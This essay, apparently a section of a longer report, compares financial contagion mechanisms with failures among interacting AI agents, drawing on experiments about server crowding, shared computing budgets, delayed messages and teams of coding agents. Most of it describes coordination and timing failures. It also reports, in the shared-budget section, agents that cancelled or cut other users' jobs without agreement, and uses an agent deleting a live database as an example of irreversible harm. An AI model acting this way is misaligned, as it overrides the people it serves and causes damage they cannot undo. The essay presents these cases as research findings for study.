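Agents that trade securities could cause fire sales, as banks do. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes herding by trading agents in a scenario about smart electricity grids, but a scenario is not evidence that such herding happens. Agents can also interfere with each other when they share servers, budgets or calendars, and there are experiments on this.

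In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two simulated servers. Server A could complete six jobs per round and server B two. In one test, the agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 went to A first. The ten that A rejected all switched to B, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. When the agents could not see the request counts, most of those that A had rejected tried A again, and the jobs were completed sooner.

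In another test, server A had just recovered from a failure, and nine agents had one round left before their deadline. Ezaki and colleagues showed all nine a record of a successful request at A. With four of the five models tested, all or nearly all the agents chose A, which completed six jobs while server B did nothing. If seven had chosen A and two had chosen B, the servers would have completed eight. With the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, most agents chose B, and they completed 4.9 jobs on average as a group.

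The agents crowded together because they were copies of one model looking at the same information. Giving each agent a different random number, with no instructions for using it, raised the average from 6.0 to 7.25 completed jobs with GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.0 to 7.25 with Gemini. When all nine agents got the same number, the averages were 5.1 and 5.5. Different numbers didn't help with Claude Haiku 5.5, whose agents all still went to A.

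A fire sale grows because each fall in price forces more selling. The losses in this experiment did not grow this way. Crowding wasted B's capacity but left A's unchanged, and the waste disappeared if the agents had one more round or if only six jobs remained.

Automatic retries could supply the missing feedback. Suppose a service can do 100 units of work a minute and receives 90 new requests a minute. Serving a request takes 1 unit and rejecting one takes 0.2. After a one-minute outage, the 90 failed requests return along with 90 new ones. The service can now serve only 80 and has to reject 100. Those 100 return the next minute with another 90, and the service handles only 77.5, then about 74 the minute after. The backlog keeps growing even though the original fault is gone. If rejections took no work, the service would clear the backlog in nine minutes. With these numbers, a backlog below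 50 shrinks and a larger one grows, so the service would recover from a half-minute outage but not a one-minute outage. Agents can prevent this by waiting longer between attempts, much as banks limit price falls by spreading out their sales.

### Many users, one budget

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that serve different people but draw on the same resource. In one of their four simulated settings, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent to run their computing jobs overnight. The shared budget was too small for all the jobs, so the agents had to decide which mattered most. The table gives the value of the completed work as a share of the best achievable:

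| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for all users | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, able to exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, no messages | 7% | 2% |

Separate agents did much worse than a single agent because one decision was split among them and each knew only its own user's jobs. Messages between the agents helped, improving results about fourfold for Opus 5 and sixfold for Sonnet 5. In a simulated clinic, however, where agents competed for appointments and could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 agents did better without messages. They found timely appointments for urgent patients, and new ones for the patients they displaced, in 81 per cent of cases without messages and 70 per cent with them.

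The agents did not rush for the budget either. As groups grew from 4 to 16 users, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents on the GPT and Qwen models were bolder, and 3.9 to 7.1 times per run they cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without agreement. But runs with such interference usually scored higher overall than runs of the same scenario without it.

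Adding a lead agent to rank work by value solved much of the problem. The Claude teams then did better than the single agent in groups of four and eight users. These results show that agents can waste a shared resource badly, but they show less of the synchronized behaviour that drives a fire sale than the server experiment does.

### Help that arrives too late

An agent may do its work correctly and still fail because a service is down, it has reached a usage limit, or a message arrives too late, just as a solvent bank can fail because it runs short of cash.

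Paliskara and colleagues also tested agents that placed a group order or booking in which one user had a special request, such as wanting only a side dish. In at least 94 per cent of runs, that user's agent had told the agent that confirmed the order. But only 47 to 67 per cent of the confirming agents had seen the message when they confirmed, because new messages had to wait until they finished what they were doing. The final order met the request 19 to 36 per cent of the time if the message was still waiting, compared with 56 to 68 per cent otherwise.

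To test whether the delay had caused the failures, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a rule that blocked confirmation until the agent had read its messages. Among the Opus 5 reruns, 73 per cent met the request with the rule and 46 per cent without it. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62 and 30 per cent. This is fairly strong evidence that late messages caused many of the failures.

Messages can also go unanswered. In the clinic, the software shut down any agent that gave five empty replies in a row, which often happened to GPT-5.6-terra agents in groups without messaging. As a result, 75 calls went unanswered, including calls from at least 63 urgent patients, none of whom got an appointment by their deadline.

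Old information can have the same effect as a missing resource. In the server experiment, the status report was two rounds out of date, so it still listed server A as unavailable after A had recovered. Agents running GPT-6 Luna missed 61 per cent of their deadlines, although the two servers had enough capacity for every job. When Ezaki and colleagues added 69 words explaining that A might recover, the figure fell to 7 per cent.

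An outage at a model provider is first a common shock, because it would stop all the agents that use the provider's models. It becomes contagion when other agents are waiting for work from the stopped agents. Provider failures also affect research. Paliskara and colleagues had to leave out three of the Opus 5 budget scenarios because of errors in the service that ran the model.

Human attention can also run out. Nagaraj and Lee assume that review becomes less effective under stress because too many actions need checking at once. Suppose a company's reviewers can check 20 actions an hour and catch 90 per cent of the errors in them. If agents propose 20 actions an hour, 10 per cent of errors get through, but if they propose 60 and the unchecked ones go ahead, 70 per cent do. If each error that gets through can reach two more agents, qk rises from 0.2 to 1.4. The company could make unchecked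 actions wait instead, but that would delay the agents that need the results.

Review time resembles a bank's net worth more than an agent's own ability to spot mistakes does, because a surge of errors uses up review time. The experiments support a close parallel between illiquidity and late messages or unavailable services. For overloaded reviewers, the parallel so far rests on a plausible assumption.

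### Mistakes that are expensive to undo

An agent's mistake, like a bank's default, can destroy value on top of the original loss. Someone may have to restore a database, correct thousands of records or compensate customers.

Default costs compound as losses pass from bank to bank, but clean-up costs fall on whoever does the cleaning up and do not enlarge the next agent's error. Suppose each unit of initial loss leads to 2.5 units in total, either because banks owe 60 per cent of their debts to one another or because each agent's output has three readers that each repeat an error 20 per cent of the time. Now add a cost of 0.5 for each unit of loss. Among banks, the total rises to 1.5/(1 − 1.5 × 0.6) = 15 if the losses reach only banks already in default. Among agents, it rises to 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75.

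Irreversible actions are the extreme case, and their cost may bear no relation to the size of the original mistake. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of an agent that deletes a live database. In their model, a shared fault occurs 3 per cent of the time, and raises the chance that an exposed agent takes such an action from 1 to 50 per cent. If g is the share of agents that are exposed and c is the share of the added risk that preventive limits remove, the average harm in the worst 5 per cent of cases is

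0.01 + 0.294 × g × (1 − c)

If every agent is exposed and there are no limits, this is 0.304. Halving either the number of exposed agents or the added risk reduces it to 0.157. Adding agents or detecting the damage faster does not change it. The detection result again assumes that review cannot stop an irreversible action.

Agents also lose value when they abandon work, much as defaulting banks do in some models when they give up projects. In the shared-budget setting, Paliskara and colleagues found that spending on jobs that never finished was strongly associated with the lower scores of larger groups. This is a correlation, and the groups also differed in other ways. Agents have only a partial counterpart to default costs, because their losses can be large but do not normally compound from agent to agent.

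### Too little trust, or too much

A loss of confidence would spread among agents as it does among banks only if agents became less reliable when they stopped relying on a sound agent. None of the experiments described here found this. An agent that doubts a claim does not use up anything comparable to the capital a bank loses when it writes down a loan.

Several experiments point to the opposite problem, in which agents assume that others will deal with something. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below 1,000 dollars per patient, but no program could do both. Some agents worked alone, and others worked in teams of nine, in which a manager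 divided the task among eight programmers.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. How a model behaves alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave on another task.

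Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all the models, single agents did better by an average of 24 points, but by only 4 points after adjusting for these three behaviours. The adjustment cannot rule out other causes, and it explained less of the gap in the news task. The teams' programs also tended to be cheaper to run, since catching more cases means treating more people, so part of the gap reflects a different trade-off between catching cases and keeping costs down.

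Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change any agent's code. The clinic results also fit this explanation. When the facts about a patient came in over several calls and Opus 5 agents failed to act on them by the deadline, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80 per cent of cases.

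Deference could amplify losses more directly. Nagaraj and Lee suppose that each agent's loss includes a fraction λ of the others' average loss. The group's average loss is then 1/(1 − λ) times what it would be if the agents ignored one another, so a λ of 0.5 doubles it. This multiplier has the same form as the limit on node depth, 1/(1 − β+).

If λ rises under stress, agents can suffer high losses at the same time even when each uses a different model and their own faults are independent. With ordinary losses of 0.15, a λ of 0.1 gives an average loss of 0.17. If λ jumps to 0.6 for all agents at once, the average rises to 0.38. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that no experiment has tested whether λ rises this way. They cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models played a trading game designed to study herding. The models followed their own information 61 to 97 per cent of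 the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for financial professionals. Unprompted agents may therefore defer less than people do, at least in calm conditions. But some models began to follow the crowd when told to maximize profit, so λ depends partly on operators' instructions.

### How close the counterparts are

In this table, a close counterpart causes harm in essentially the same way as the financial mechanism. A partial counterpart resembles the financial mechanism but lacks the feedback that makes financial losses grow, or has that feedback only in theory.

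| Mechanism in finance | Candidate among AI agents | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common shocks | A fault in a model that many agents use | Measurements of shared errors; a mathematical model of the losses | Close, but mainly enlarges the initial shock |
| Contagious links | An attack or a persuasive request that works on one agent after another | Mathematical model | Close in form, with no measured rates |
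| Default costs | Clean-up, irreversible actions and abandoned work | Mathematical model; a correlation in one simulated setting | Partial |
| Markdowns before default | Agents that stop relying on a sound colleague | No experiment here shows it; several show too much reliance instead | None |
| Fire sales | Crowding onto one server; automatic retries | Experiments with simulated servers; arithmetic only for retries | Partial |
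| Illiquidity | Late messages, unavailable services and overloaded reviewers | Experiments in simulated settings; an assumption for reviewers | Close |
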